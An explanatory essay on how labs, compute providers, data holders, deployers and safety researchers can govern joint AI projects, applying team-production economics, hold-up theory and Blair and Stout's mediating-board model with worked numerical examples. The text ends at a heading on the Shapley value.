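# Governing joint AI projects among labs, compute providers and safety researchers

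## Why inseparable contributions are hard to govern by contract

A large artificial intelligence (AI) system is usually the work of several organisations. Some hold the data a model learns from, and others own the compute (the chips and data centres it trains and runs on). A laboratory trains the model and keeps its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Safety researchers test the model for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to prevent it, and deployers build the model into products. Governance of a joint AI project means the arrangements by which these parties settle who controls the shared assets, who must do what, and who gets the income.

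Economists have studied this kind of work, which they call team production, since 1972. Contributions to it can be inseparable, meaning that nobody can determine what share of the joint result came from whom. A diagnostic model, for example, may be worthless if any one of three inputs is missing: a hospital's records, the computing cluster or the training method. Each party could then claim the whole value, and the claims would add up to several times what there is to divide. Researchers have tried to measure contributions directly, especially those of data, but most contracts have to be written without such a measure. The parties either fix the shares beforehand, which rewards people who hold back effort, or leave the division until later, which rewards haggling.

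### What each party puts in and could lose

Outsiders can see only part of how these parties depend on one another. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025) describes a Stanford project that uses public documents alone to map the flows of models, data, infrastructure, money and staff between AI companies. Many of the terms are covered by confidentiality clauses, and companies disclose different things about the same relationship in different places. Cen's list of actors ranges from chip makers and cloud companies to data managers and application developers, but does not include safety researchers.

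For governance, the size of a contribution matters less than how much of it the contributor could recover if the project ended. A project-specific investment is money, equipment or effort that would lose much of its value if that happened.

Compute providers put in the most money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew on the registration papers for Anthropic's share listing and put the compute commitments of the company, which develops the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion. Chips and buildings keep some value without the original customer, because another lab can rent them at the market price. Contracts differ in how firmly they bind the supplier. SpaceX rents capacity in two data-centre clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a right to cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom, a chip supplier, looks more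 exposed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that the notes cover Anthropic's chip rent and that the interest compounds instead of being paid in cash.

The lab has sunk its money into training runs and into the knowledge of the people who ran them. A half-finished run has little resale value, and finished weights bring in no revenue without compute to run them on. A data holder keeps its data whatever happens to the project, but it can lose the money it spent preparing the data for one particular partner. It can also lose bargaining power, because its partners need the records less once a model has learned from them.

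Deployers invest in connecting the model to their own tools and testing it on their own tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes them as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although it is they who adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. They can lose access overnight. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and temporarily withdrew both models from everyone, as the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer recounts in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*

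Safety researchers probably have the least to sell outside the project. They can use a general method for testing models at another lab, but most of what they learn from months of studying the internals of one set of weights does not transfer, and it is useful only as long as the lab grants access.

### A monitor who keeps the residual

*A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) quotes the standard definition of team production, which comes from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. Team production uses several types of resources, its product is "not a sum of separable outputs of each cooperating resource", and the resources do not all belong to one person. An AI project with the contributors just described meets all three conditions.

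Inseparable contributions lead to two kinds of waste. If the members have agreed on fixed shares, each is tempted to shirk, or contribute less than is best for the project, because the others bear most of the loss. If they have agreed on nothing, they turn to rent-seeking, spending effort on enlarging their own shares instead of the total gain.

Alchian and Demsetz proposed putting one member in charge of monitoring the others, who become employees on a fixed wage equal to what they could earn elsewhere. The monitor keeps the residual, the income left after all fixed payments. Any shirking reduces the monitor's income, so the monitor has good reason to watch closely, and because the others' wages are fixed, they have no shares to argue over.

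This may work for interchangeable labour. Blair and Stout object that it ignores the important case, in which several members bring something unique and must commit it before they know their reward. Suppose a safety team could earn 10 elsewhere and must first spend 5 on learning a particular model. A wage of 10 would leave the team 5 worse off than working elsewhere, so it would either decline or join without learning the model. A compute provider with a purpose-built cluster and a hospital with rare records would reason the same way. If any one of them gets the residual, the others lose their reason to commit.

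The monitor must also be able to see effort. A lab can check whether a cloud company delivered its chips on time. It is harder to check whether evaluators searched as hard as they could for a hidden flaw, because a report that finds no flaw can result from either a weak search or a clean model.

### Holmström's theorem

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström asked whether a well-designed contract could replace the monitor. He considered a team that pays its members exactly what it earns and in which nobody can observe individual effort. He proved that no such contract makes full effort by everyone an equilibrium, a state in which no member gains by changing their own effort alone. A member works as hard as the project needs only if they receive the full value of each extra unit of output they produce. A team of three would therefore have to pay out three units for each extra unit it earned,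 which it cannot do if it pays out only what it earns.

Suppose a compute provider, a lab and a safety team choose efforts e1, e2 and e3. Their joint output is Y = 3(e1·e2·e3)^(1/3), and each member bears a cost of e²/2 for an effort of e. The efforts are inseparable because they are multiplied together, so output is zero if any one of them is zero. When all three choose the same effort e, output is 3e and the total cost is 3e²/2. The net gain is largest at e = 1, where output is 3 and the total cost is 1.5, leaving a net gain of 1.5, or 0.5 for each member.

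If the three members agree to share output equally, each receives only a third of what their extra effort produces. Starting from equal efforts, a small increase in one member's effort raises output by the same amount, so the member gains 1/3 per unit of extra effort, at a cost of e per unit. Each therefore stops at e = 1/3. Output falls to 1, costs total 1/6, and the net gain is 5/6, slightly more than half of what was possible.

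Members would not keep a promise to give full effort. If two of them did, the third would do best with an effort of about 0.52, which would raise its own gain from 0.50 to 0.67 and cut the gain of each of the others to 0.30. Unequal shares do not help in this example. If one member gets a half share and the others get a quarter each, output is about 0.94 and the net gain is 0.79.

There is also a worse equilibrium, in which no one contributes. If two members contribute nothing, the third's effort produces nothing, so the third has no reason to contribute either. A project that would profit everyone can therefore fail to start even when each member acts reasonably.

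Holmström's solution drops the requirement that the team keep all it earns. Each member receives 1 if Y reaches 3, and an outsider takes the entire output if it falls short. When the others give full effort, a member who does the same nets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and a member who gives any less is paid nothing. Full effort is now an equilibrium, although the one in which nobody contributes remains.

Under this penalty, if one member manages only 0.9, whether through bad luck or laziness, output is 2.90 and all three lose their pay. The outsider profits from this failure, because it gets nothing if the team succeeds. It can pay one member a little more than 1 to fall just short, collect nearly 3, and still have nearly 2 after the bribe. The bribed member comes out slightly ahead, while the other two have each spent 1/2 for nothing. Members who foresee this will not make the effort. This is why, as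 Blair and Stout relate it, the outsider must have no control rights with which to influence the team's result.

AI projects will find that condition hard to meet, because the companies rich enough to act as the outsider tend to be suppliers too. Rijo reports that Google, which supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The parallel is loose, since Google would also lose as an investor if Anthropic did badly. But some of Google's money depends on the targets, and Google has some influence over whether Anthropic meets them.

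### Hold-up

Hold-up can occur even in a team where nobody shirks. After one partner has made an investment specific to the project, another can use that investment to force better terms.

Suppose a project will be worth 120. A compute provider must spend 80 on a cluster that could be resold for 20, and a lab must spend 20 on work that has no use outside the project. The project is worthwhile because it yields 20 more than it costs. But if the two cannot commit to a division beforehand, they have to bargain after the money is spent, when what each paid no longer affects its bargaining position. If they part, the provider has 20 and the lab has nothing, so by staying together they have 100 more to share. If they split the 100 equally, the provider ends up with 70 and the lab with 50. The provider expects to lose 10 on its outlay of 80, so it does not build the cluster, and the net gain of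 20 is lost.

A binding promise to pay the provider any amount between 80 and 100 would save the project, but it would be hard to write. The parties would have to specify how much compute a model two years away will need, which safety tests a new capability will require, and what a fair price will be once hardware costs have changed. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, adds that a promise rigid enough to prevent exploitation would also prevent reasonable changes. For example, a platform that hosts other firms' AI agents may have to raise its fees when computing costs rise, or stop sending work to an agent that has become unsafe.

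In Xie's model, the firms that build such agents underinvest because the platform sets its terms after they have invested. A developer invests an amount e at a cost of ce²/2, where c is a constant. In the most extreme version, the platform leaves the developer only what it could earn elsewhere, r for each unit invested, so the developer chooses e = r/c, regardless of what the work is worth on the platform. If each unit is worth 1 on the platform and only 0.2 elsewhere, the developer invests a fifth of what it would if it kept the full value. The underinvestment also hurts the platform, because an agent that handles payments reliably makes the booking and purchasing agents around it more useful.

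His remedy is portability, a right to take workflow settings, task records and reputation to another platform. This raises r and leaves the first platform free to change its terms. Portability works only if the second platform accepts the records as genuine and relevant, and it helps rivals profit from investment the first platform fostered. The argument is purely theoretical, but it describes the position of any deployer who has built a business around one lab's model.

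### Ownership as protection

In papers published in 1986 and 1990, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed hold-up in terms of property rights. If a contract cannot settle everything in advance, somebody must have the right to decide what it leaves open, and they equated that right with ownership. An owner can exclude others from the asset, which strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining and so protects the owner's investment. Blair and Stout summarise the theory as recommending that ownership go to the party whose project-specific investment is most critical to success.

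In the example, if the compute provider owns the weights as well as the cluster, it can run the model by itself when talks with the lab break down. Suppose this would earn it 60, compared with 20 from reselling the cluster. Cooperation adds another 60, which the two split, so the provider gets 90 and the lab gets 30. Both recover their outlay, and the project goes ahead. But if the provider could earn 100 alone, nearly as much as with the lab, cooperation would add only 20. The lab's half would be 10, less than the 20 it spends, so the lab would stay away. Giving the provider ownership would then have moved the problem from the provider to the lab. When parties can choose how much to invest, the party without ownership invests less rather than nothing. In a project where one of five contributors is the owner, the other four are in that position.

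In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) used the theory to ask how AI will shift control inside firms. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. The three divide the surplus according to what each adds to the groupings that could form. A manager who owns the local asset could produce something without headquarters, and this fallback strengthens the manager's incentive to invest. Central ownership removes the fallback but allows coordination. Central ownership is certain to do better if coordination multiplies the return on a manager's investment by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the fraction of that return the manager could realise alone. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6.

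This changes if the managers hold knowledge that nobody can transfer. Owning the assets then gives headquarters no added incentive, because the assets are useless without that knowledge, and local ownership produces more total value. AI weakens this case for local ownership by turning what people know into databases and model weights, which headquarters can own.

The same reasoning applies to data holders in an AI project. A hospital has a strong bargaining position while only its clinicians can interpret its records. Once a model has learned to interpret them, the hospital has much less to withhold, and if it expects this, it will put less work into preparing the data. Giving the lab ownership of the weights protects the lab's investment but leaves the hospital worse off.

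Ownership may not motivate even the owner to put in effort. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, on whose work Blair and Stout build, showed that an owner can sometimes earn more by threatening to sell the venture to a third party than by investing in it, profiting from what the others have already invested. They suggested that the members might do better to give control to an outsider who has not invested in the venture, which is the idea behind the mediating body.

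### Free-riding on safety

Each party would rather leave safety work to another. Laufer's article in Fast Company Middle East gives the example of software that summarises physicians' notes. The developer of the underlying model decides on its training, general evaluation and safeguards, while the medical software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. The developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. A safety rule for either company also changes the other's incentives.

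*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) sets out the model behind the article, which has since been published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In the model's simplest form, a developer brings a product to some level of safety, at a cost equal to the square of that level. A downstream firm then raises the level further, at a cost equal to the square of what it adds. Revenue equals the final level. If the two share revenue equally, each contributes 1/4 and earns a profit of 0.1875, and the product ends at 1/2. Their combined profit would be highest if each contributed 1/2, for a final level of 1. This is Holmström's sharing problem with two members, in which each contributes half of what would be best for them jointly because it receives only half the return.

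Now a regulator requires only the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer cut its own safety work to zero, because its partner must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. The downstream firm does all the work up to 0.49 and is left with a profit of about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. A floor of 0.38 is worse, because by the same formulas the product then ends at 0.38. In Laufer and colleagues' version, the firms renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49. The developer then keeps doing some safety work but takes 88 per cent of the revenue, and the final level is again 0.49.

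In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They proved that, with costs of this quadratic form, some weak rule backfires whenever both firms would have invested in both attributes without regulation, provided that the two attributes do not conflict too strongly. Floors on the downstream firm can have this effect, with or without a lower floor on the developer, but a floor on the developer alone cannot. The proof shows how common the effect is in the model, but not how often actual laws produce it.

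Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find the effect. His model has one developer and several competing downstream firms, and it measures safety work by the amount of training data used for it. He attributes the difference to the quadratic costs and lack of downstream competition in the model of Laufer and colleagues. In the formulas, the two models differ in how downstream firms respond to the developer's work. In the Laufer model, a downstream firm without a floor adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts back ends up with a worse product and less revenue. A floor removes that deterrent. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms top up the developer's work to a target of their own, so a floor below that target changes nothing. The Laufer assumption seems more realistic for flaws buried deep in the base model, since a deployer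 cannot fix flaws it cannot find. Tsoy's is more natural for problems like toxic language, which a deployer can train away with its own data.

Tsoy does find that the developer may underinvest, because it earns from safety only through the fees it negotiates, which return only part of the benefit. In one case, the firms pay by subscription and also do some safety training themselves. If the developer has half the bargaining power and its data transfers moderately well to the firms' tasks (an exponent of 1/2 in his formula), it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The products do not become less safe in this case, because every firm makes up the shortfall, but the firms pay many times over for work that the developer could have done once. They would pay the developer more if they could act together, but each negotiates alone, which Tsoy calls a collective-action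 problem. He leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the shortfall could well be larger, since much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers of any of these companies.

Liability law could in principle make each party pay for its own neglect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accident law that, when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them without liability encourages that party to underinvest in prevention. Current rules often do this. For example, a human supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

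Laufer and colleagues show that rules for both firms at once can do much better. In the example with equal shares, a safety floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and raises each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25, the best the two could achieve together. A mere promise would not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its half, the downstream firm would have gained by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1, with a profit of 0.31, and the developer would have foreseen this. Both firms would therefore be willing to pay for a way to enforce the agreement, up to the amount they gain from it.

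## What a mediating body is and what keeps it impartial

A mediating body is a third party to which the contributors to a project give control over their shared assets, their duties and their rewards. Blair and Stout, who call it a "mediating hierarch", repeat a story from the economist Steven Cheung about labourers in China before communism. The labourers hired themselves out in teams to pull boats upriver, and each team itself hired a man to whip any member who slowed down, presumably because nobody would pull hard without being sure that the others would too.

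Unlike an overseer who can see which workers are slacking, a mediator often can't tell who is falling short in an AI project whose contributions are inseparable. It still has to divide duties and rewards well enough that everyone is willing to invest, without knowing exactly what each party's investment produced.

### An outsider who owns the assets

In Rajan and Zingales's 1998 model, as Blair and Stout describe it, an outsider owns the shared assets and makes no project-specific investment. The outsider allocates the team's output and can dismiss a member or break up the team. In return, it receives a nominal share of the output. Blair adds in *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs* that the outsider lets teams compete to use the assets and picks the one that can deliver the highest total output.

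The outsider's share gives it a reason to care about the total. Because it has invested nothing of its own, it has nothing to protect at the members' expense. Rajan and Zingales wrote that the outsider holds power so that the important contributors "do not use the power of ownership against each other".

In the earlier hold-up example, a compute provider spends 80 and a lab spends 20 on a project worth 120. Giving an outsider 1 per cent of the project, or 1.2, leaves 118.8, which covers both outlays with a gain of 18.8. If the outsider splits that gain evenly, the provider gets 89.4 and the lab gets 29.4, so both have reason to invest.

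But once the cluster is built, the outsider earns 1.2 however it divides the rest. It could pay the provider 21, just above the cluster's resale value of 20, and give the lab 97.8. The lab would get 68.4 more than under the even split, so the lab could offer the outsider a bribe many times larger than 1.2 to choose this division. A small share of the total removes the outsider's own reason to cheat anyone, but gives it little reason to refuse a bribe.

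Repeating the project helps deter cheating, though it deters some parties more than others. If the project recurred every year, a cheated provider would not build again, and the outsider would lose 1.2 a year, which is worth 12 today at an interest rate of 10 per cent. The lab would lose its gain of 9.4 a year, worth 94, which is more than it could get by cheating once. A lab that will need this provider again therefore has good reason not to bribe the outsider, but a lab about to change suppliers would not lose those future gains and can afford the bribe.

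### The board as a court of appeal

Rajan and Zingales thought their outsider resembled the passive shareholders of a large company. Blair and Stout found this odd, because shareholders are supposed to receive the residual and the outsider gets only a nominal share. They divided the outsider's job between the corporation and its board of directors. The corporation, which the law treats as a person separate from everyone who contributes to it, owns the assets and keeps any income it has not yet paid out. The board decides what happens to the assets and the income. Directors mostly receive a fixed fee, sometimes with a few shares.

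This arrangement also deals with the outsider in Holmström's theorem, who could profit by bribing a member to fall short. A corporation can hold the undistributed surplus, but it has no private interest in profiting from it, and its directors may not take it for themselves. Companies do retain a large share of their profits. In a 1968 study that Blair and Stout cite, the median listed American company paid out roughly half of its profits as dividends.

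The members give up a lot of control in exchange. Steve Jobs, for example, co-founded Apple in 1976, and by 1985 its board had stripped him of his day-to-day responsibilities. According to Blair and Stout, founders accept this risk because others would hold back their own investments if the founders stayed in control.

Directors act as what Blair and Stout call an internal "court of appeals" for disputes that nobody lower down has settled, rather than running the company from day to day. Blair lists the decisions that American corporate law gives to the board, including hiring and dismissing the chief executive, setting executive pay, declaring dividends, issuing shares and planning mergers. The contributors' interests are likely to clash on these matters. For example, creditors may want the company to keep its cash while shareholders want a dividend. Most disputes never reach the board,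 because the parties would rather compromise than hand the matter to directors who may be ill-informed or erratic.

Judges mostly stay out of disputes inside a firm as well. A court will hear a complaint by one firm that another delivered late or charged too much, but not the same complaint by one division of a firm against another. Blair and Stout see an advantage in this, because a court generally has to find for one side, while people inside the organisation can trade one thing for another over time, such as a larger office now for a raise next year. Those people also know the circumstances and have to live with the result.

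This arrangement does not guarantee fair shares. Each indispensable member has to get somewhat more than it could earn elsewhere, but Blair and Stout expect political power to decide much of how the rest is divided. They also call the arrangement a second-best solution. In their example, a lazy or careless board wastes half of the gain from working together, yet the members may still prefer it to ownership by one of them if single ownership would deter the others from making almost any investment.

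### What keeps the mediator faithful

Blair and Stout ask, "If directors are despots, why should they be benevolent?" Part of their answer is that directors want to keep their positions. If an important group gets less than the minimum it will accept, it leaves, the coalition breaks up and the directors lose their seats.

This protects members less than it may seem to. The safety team in the earlier example could earn 10 elsewhere and must spend 5 learning the model, so it will join only for at least 15. Once it has spent the 5, it will stay for anything above 10, and a board that cares only about holding the coalition together could pay it 11. The board's fear of departures protects what members could earn elsewhere, but not their project-specific investment, which by definition they cannot take with them. Blair and Stout concede that the constraint is not tight, but say that it discourages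 extreme abuses.

The law also bans self-dealing. Directors may not make unfair contracts with their own company or take business opportunities that belong to it. The ban is narrow, and courts will usually not intervene if a board builds a lavish headquarters or gives the company's money to its favourite charities. Blair and Stout think this is about right. Theft by a director hurts every contributor, so a lawsuit over it serves them all. But if any contributor could sue over any unwelcome decision, each would use the threat of a suit to extract concessions.

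Blair and Stout compare the ban on directors taking a company's surplus with a rule for nonprofit organisations that the legal scholar Henry Hansmann analysed in 1980. Directors of a nonprofit cannot pay its earnings to themselves, so donors and clients can trust them to deliver the promised service. Company directors who cannot take the surplus may as well use their power for the people who produced it. The comparison is imperfect because a nonprofit has no shareholders, whereas a company's board can pay the surplus to its shareholders, who are only one class of contributor, and directors paid in shares benefit when it does. Blair and Stout noted in 1999 that companies were already moving towards paying directors in shares.

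The last part of Blair and Stout's answer is reputation and social norms. Directors who hope for seats on other boards want people to think well of them. The economist Oliver Williamson held that all trust in business comes from such calculations. Blair and Stout disagree. They think a mediator must stay honest even when careful calculation favours betrayal, and that companies can look for such people and support them with strong norms. This is probably true, but it is hard to build into a charter. Reputation may also be a weaker safeguard in an industry where a few investors fill most of the boards, because a director may do better by pleasing those investors than by becoming known for fairness.

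Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole, in a passage that Blair and Stout quote, named two qualities of a good arbitrator. The arbitrator must know the situation well enough to approximate what the parties would have agreed if they had been able to write a complete contract, and must be independent, with no interest in one side's success and no side contract with anyone. The two qualities are hard to find in one person. An insider knows the facts but may have kept close ties with one of the organisation's divisions, while an outsider such as a court has to pay to become informed. In an AI project, the engineers who can judge whether a training run really needed more compute have probably worked for a lab or a chip supplier.

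Tirole's 1986 work on collusion treats an organisation as a chain of supervisors and subordinates who may make private bargains at the expense of whoever is at the top. In his model such coalitions always reduce efficiency, and he concluded that side payments "ought to be fought". He also noted that sociologists think most organisations would break down without countless everyday acts of cooperation between their members. Blair and Stout emphasise this because they believe much of what a team gains comes from members dealing directly with one another. A rule against side deals should therefore cover deals that influence the mediator's decision, but leave a lab and its chip supplier free to solve an engineering problem together.

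### Six tests of impartiality

Blair and Stout's argument and the work they build on imply six conditions, though Blair and Stout do not list them. Each condition blocks a way for one contributor to take control of the decision.

1. The body has no stake in how the gain is divided. A cloud company that sells the project its compute fails this test, because every rise in the price of compute is income for it.
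2. No single member appoints, pays or removes it. A chair whom the largest investor can dismiss fails, even if the investor has never threatened to do it.
3. It has real authority over the shared assets. A committee that can only recommend who may use the model's weights fails.
4. It has access to the facts. A panel that sees only the lab's summary of a training run cannot tell whether the supplier's bill for it is right.
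5. There are barriers to side deals. A director who is free to take a well-paid post with one of the parties a month after ruling in its favour fails.
6. No member gains by leaving or by going around the body. A project fails if the lab may copy the weights and carry on alone.

The first test allows some pay that depends on results, but not paying a director in one member's shares. Rajan and Zingales's outsider, who gets 1 per cent of the total, passes because that sum is the same whoever gets the rest.

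A body that meets five of these six conditions may still be worth little to most contributors, because another contributor needs only one way to influence the decision. Authority can even make matters worse if the other conditions aren't met. An advisory committee loyal to the largest investor is a nuisance, but a committee with the same loyalty and full control over the weights can take everything the other members have invested. Meeting all six conditions doesn't make a body competent or hard-working either, and the careless board that wastes half the gain could meet all six.

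### When members can leave

The sixth test contains a tension. Members who can leave keep the body honest, but members who can leave easily need not obey it.

In the example with the compute provider and the lab, the provider can resell its cluster for 20 and the lab has nothing to sell. The mediator can therefore pay the provider anything between 20 and 118.8 without either of them leaving. An award near 20 could ruin the provider, which has spent 80. If the cluster would resell for 75, the provider would leave if awarded less than that, so being able to leave would limit its loss to 5.

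If the lab can copy the jointly trained model and earn 60 with it alone, the mediator has to give the lab at least 60 to stay, which leaves at most 58.8 for the provider. The provider foresees this and does not build the cluster. A provider that resells the cluster gets back some of its own money, but a lab that copies the model takes something the provider paid for. A sensible reading of the sixth test therefore lets members take back what they brought, but not take what they made together.

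Company law makes roughly this distinction between partnerships and corporations. Blair points out that a partner in an ordinary partnership can leave at any time and force the others to buy out the departing share or sell the business. A shareholder in a corporation can't force either, and can at most sell the shares to somebody else. The corporation keeps its assets until the board decides to pay some of them out, which made it possible to finance specialised, long-lived assets such as railway tracks. Model weights are harder to lock in than tracks because a departing member can take a copy.

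People who cannot take anything with them can still stop working. In June 2014 the board of Market Basket, a family-owned grocery chain in New England, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. The board had full legal authority to do this, but it could not make employees work. Thousands of employees and customers boycotted the stores and demanded him back, until the two sides of the family made a deal in late August. Industry specialists estimated that the boycott cost more than $10 million a day.

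The same family had an earlier dispute over a member who bypassed the arrangement. According to Blair, two brothers had apparently agreed to split the wealth from the business evenly between their families. One died young, and the other kept expanding the company. Courts later found that he had moved some of its wealth into related firms that only his branch of the family owned. A lab could do much the same by developing the next version of a joint model in a subsidiary outside the project.

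### The case against the theory

When Blair and Stout published their theory, most American scholars of company law held the rival view, shareholder primacy, that directors should run a company to maximise its value to shareholders. Many defenders of this view accept that employees and creditors also make project-specific investments, but argue that these groups can protect themselves adequately by contract. That argument is weak where contributions are inseparable and the future is uncertain, because nobody knows how to write adequate contracts under those conditions.

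*The Team Production Model as a Paradigm* (Cheffins, 2014) reports a different defence from the law professor Jonathan Macey. Macey thinks that no law binds executives to put shareholders first, but he values the norm as a benchmark because it helps people recognise when managers are serving themselves. This seems to be the most serious objection for anyone designing a mediating body. Outsiders can tell when a board misses a single goal, but a board that balances five interests can defend almost any decision as a concession to one of them. Blair and Stout's own account of the 1980s and 1990s is similarly loose. American companies shifted income from employees to shareholders, which Blair and Stout explained as boards responding either to changes in the markets for labour and capital or to the growing political weight of large investors. Their theory would have fitted a shift in the other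 direction just as well, so it offers little help to a contributor who feels cheated.

Critics also dispute the theory's description of the law. Gubler, in *Testing the Normative Desirability of the Mediating Hierarch*, thinks the theory is right that the board decides but almost certainly wrong about how it decides. Courts in Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American companies, tell directors to maximise shareholders' profit. Judges rarely overrule a business decision, but Gubler finds that other pressures are enough to push boards towards that goal. Companies pay their executives in shares, lawyers remind boards of their duties, and a low share price invites a takeover.

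In 1985 Delaware's supreme court allowed directors who were resisting a takeover to consider its effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. Within a year it suggested that such considerations must also bring shareholders some benefit. Blair and Stout argue that considering these groups usually does benefit shareholders over the whole life of a company. Employees who expect a board to protect them will accept lower wages and learn more skills that are useful only at that company, which benefits the first shareholders. Later shareholders might gain by breaking this bargain, so the board needs the power to refuse.

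Directors have to want to use the freedom the courts allow them. Blair notes that the law professor Lucian Bebchuk has long argued for giving shareholders more power, because he believes managers otherwise use their own power to destroy value. If boards came to depend more on shareholders, they would have less reason to mediate. Paying directors in shares does the same, and by the first of the six tests it does more damage than any court ruling, because it gives them a stake in the division.

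Another group of critics doubts that boards are independent at all. John Coates argued in 1999 that very few American boards were disinterested enough to mediate. Gubler replies that Coates wrote before the reforms that followed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, and that stock exchange rules have since made the boards of listed companies largely independent. This reply is only partly convincing, because a director with no ties to management can still owe the seat to a powerful investor.

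Cheffins thinks that activist hedge funds have made Blair and Stout's theory out of date. These funds buy stakes in listed companies and campaign for higher returns. He calls their success an "inconvenient truth" for Blair and Stout, who based their case partly on how little control shareholders had. Directors who would like to balance everyone's interests may now feel that they must put shareholders first. Cheffins also criticizes the period before shareholder primacy, which Stout later praised. In the 1950s and 1960s, nearly half of the directors of public companies also worked for them as executives, and fewer than a quarter were truly independent.

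Bratton (2021), in *Team Production Revisited*, argues that the model still describes companies well despite the power shareholders have gained. He thinks most of his colleagues did not adopt it because they want to hold managers to account and believe the law does too little of this, while the model implies that markets and courts constrain managers adequately and that encouraging investment matters more. Bratton regards the choice between these views as a judgment call heavily influenced by ideology. He adds that the more power shareholders acquire, the more pressing it becomes to ask who holds them to account. He and Cheffins disagree less than it seems, because a board can keep its legal authority while investors gain influence over how it uses that authority.

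British evidence supports this reading. In *Team Production Theory Across the Waves*, Cheffins and Williams found that boards hold a central place in British companies, even though the United Kingdom's company law is much friendlier to shareholders than America's. They also point to private agreement as a way for participants to set up the kind of governance that Blair and Stout describe. This second point is more useful for joint AI projects because the partners are writing their own rules. They need to know whether a board could mediate under a charter written for the purpose more than whether existing boards do.

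Gubler proposes testing whether anyone wants such a charter by counting how often the founders of publicly traded limited liability companies (LLCs) choose an independent board together with the goal of maximising profit for the firm as a whole. LLCs suit this test because, unlike Delaware corporations, they can opt out of the goal of maximising shareholders' profit. The count would need careful interpretation, because Mohsen Manesh found that about half of publicly traded LLCs and limited partnerships eliminate their directors' fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty. Some may have done so to let the board weigh everyone's interests, and others to let insiders enrich themselves. The clearest sign of demand would be a company that keeps the duties and states the broader goal.

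A low count would be weak evidence. Gubler notes that few LLCs are publicly traded, and that most of those are investment firms, whose contributors have little to disagree about. Contributors to a project that combines hospital records, chips and safety research have far more to disagree about.

### Labs with a few large investors

Blair and Stout apply the model mainly to public corporations with widely dispersed shares, a restriction that matters a great deal for AI. Where a few investors hold most of the shares, they choose the board, control it tightly and often help manage the company. Special voting rules can give minority shareholders some seats, but Blair and Stout write that directors elected this way act less like disinterested trustees and more like legislators who defend their own constituents.

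A stock market listing does not change this by itself. Blair and Stout count a company as private if one shareholder or group effectively controls it, even when the public owns some shares. Cheffins makes a related point about companies whose founders keep voting control through a special class of shares. A dominant shareholder leaves the people who run the company little freedom.

The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an ordinary board to mediate in a lab that depends on a few large investors. If one investor can replace the directors, the board fails the second test. If that investor also sells the lab its chips, it has a stake in the price of compute, and the board may also fail the first test. Blair and Stout expect founders to keep a firm closely held while their own contribution matters most, and to give up control by going public when they need large project-specific investments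 from others. Labs that take such investments from a handful of very large companies don't follow this sequence. They have the problem that a mediating body is meant to solve, but lack the scattered shareholders who would leave a board free to mediate.

Research on start-ups suggests a partial solution. Brian Broughman's model, which Blair describes, has a board with one member representing the entrepreneur, one representing the venture capitalist, and a neutral director who casts the deciding vote. The venture capitalist favours caution because it holds preferred shares, which are paid first, while the entrepreneur holds common shares and favours risk. If either side controls the board, it chooses the option it prefers, even when another would create more total value.

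An invented example shows why the neutral vote helps. Suppose selling the company now would bring the investor 50 and the entrepreneur 10, a gamble would bring them 20 and 45 on average, and a cautious expansion would bring them 40 each. An investor in control would sell, for a total of 60, and an entrepreneur in control would gamble, for a total of 65. Now suppose a neutral director votes for whichever proposal has the higher total. If the investor proposes a sale, the entrepreneur can win by proposing the gamble, which leaves the investor with 20. The investor does better to propose the expansion, which wins against either alternative because its total is 80. The neutral director only has to be known to be impartial, and doesn't need to be clever or a good negotiator.

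Simone Sepe has instead proposed that companies with several kinds of investor explicitly assign directors to represent particular groups. Blair thinks this sounds very similar to the mediating hierarchy, but it looks closer to the legislature that she and Stout warned about in 1999, unless the board also has members who belong to no group. The proposal also faces a legal obstacle, because recent Delaware decisions seem to make all directors answerable to the common shareholders, no matter which group they were chosen to represent.

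Broughman's solution works for the two parties in his model, who both hold shares and have a board seat. An AI lab's founders and its main investor could choose a neutral director together, and neither would control the deciding vote. But the hospital that supplied the records and the team that tested the model would have no say in the choice. If the director judges proposals by what they bring to the two shareholders, as in the example, the director will choose an option that brings them 5 more even if it leaves the hospital 30 worse off.

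## Measuring each contribution with Data Shapley and FlexOlmo

The case for a mediating body depends on nobody being able to tell how much of an AI system each contributor produced. If someone could measure this cheaply, the parties could write the measure into a contract, and the hospital and the testing team would get their fair share without needing a say in who sits on the board. Researchers have made the most progress on measuring the contribution of training data. Data Shapley estimates what each piece of data contributed to a finished model. FlexOlmo, a language model design from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model from the start.

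### The Shapley value

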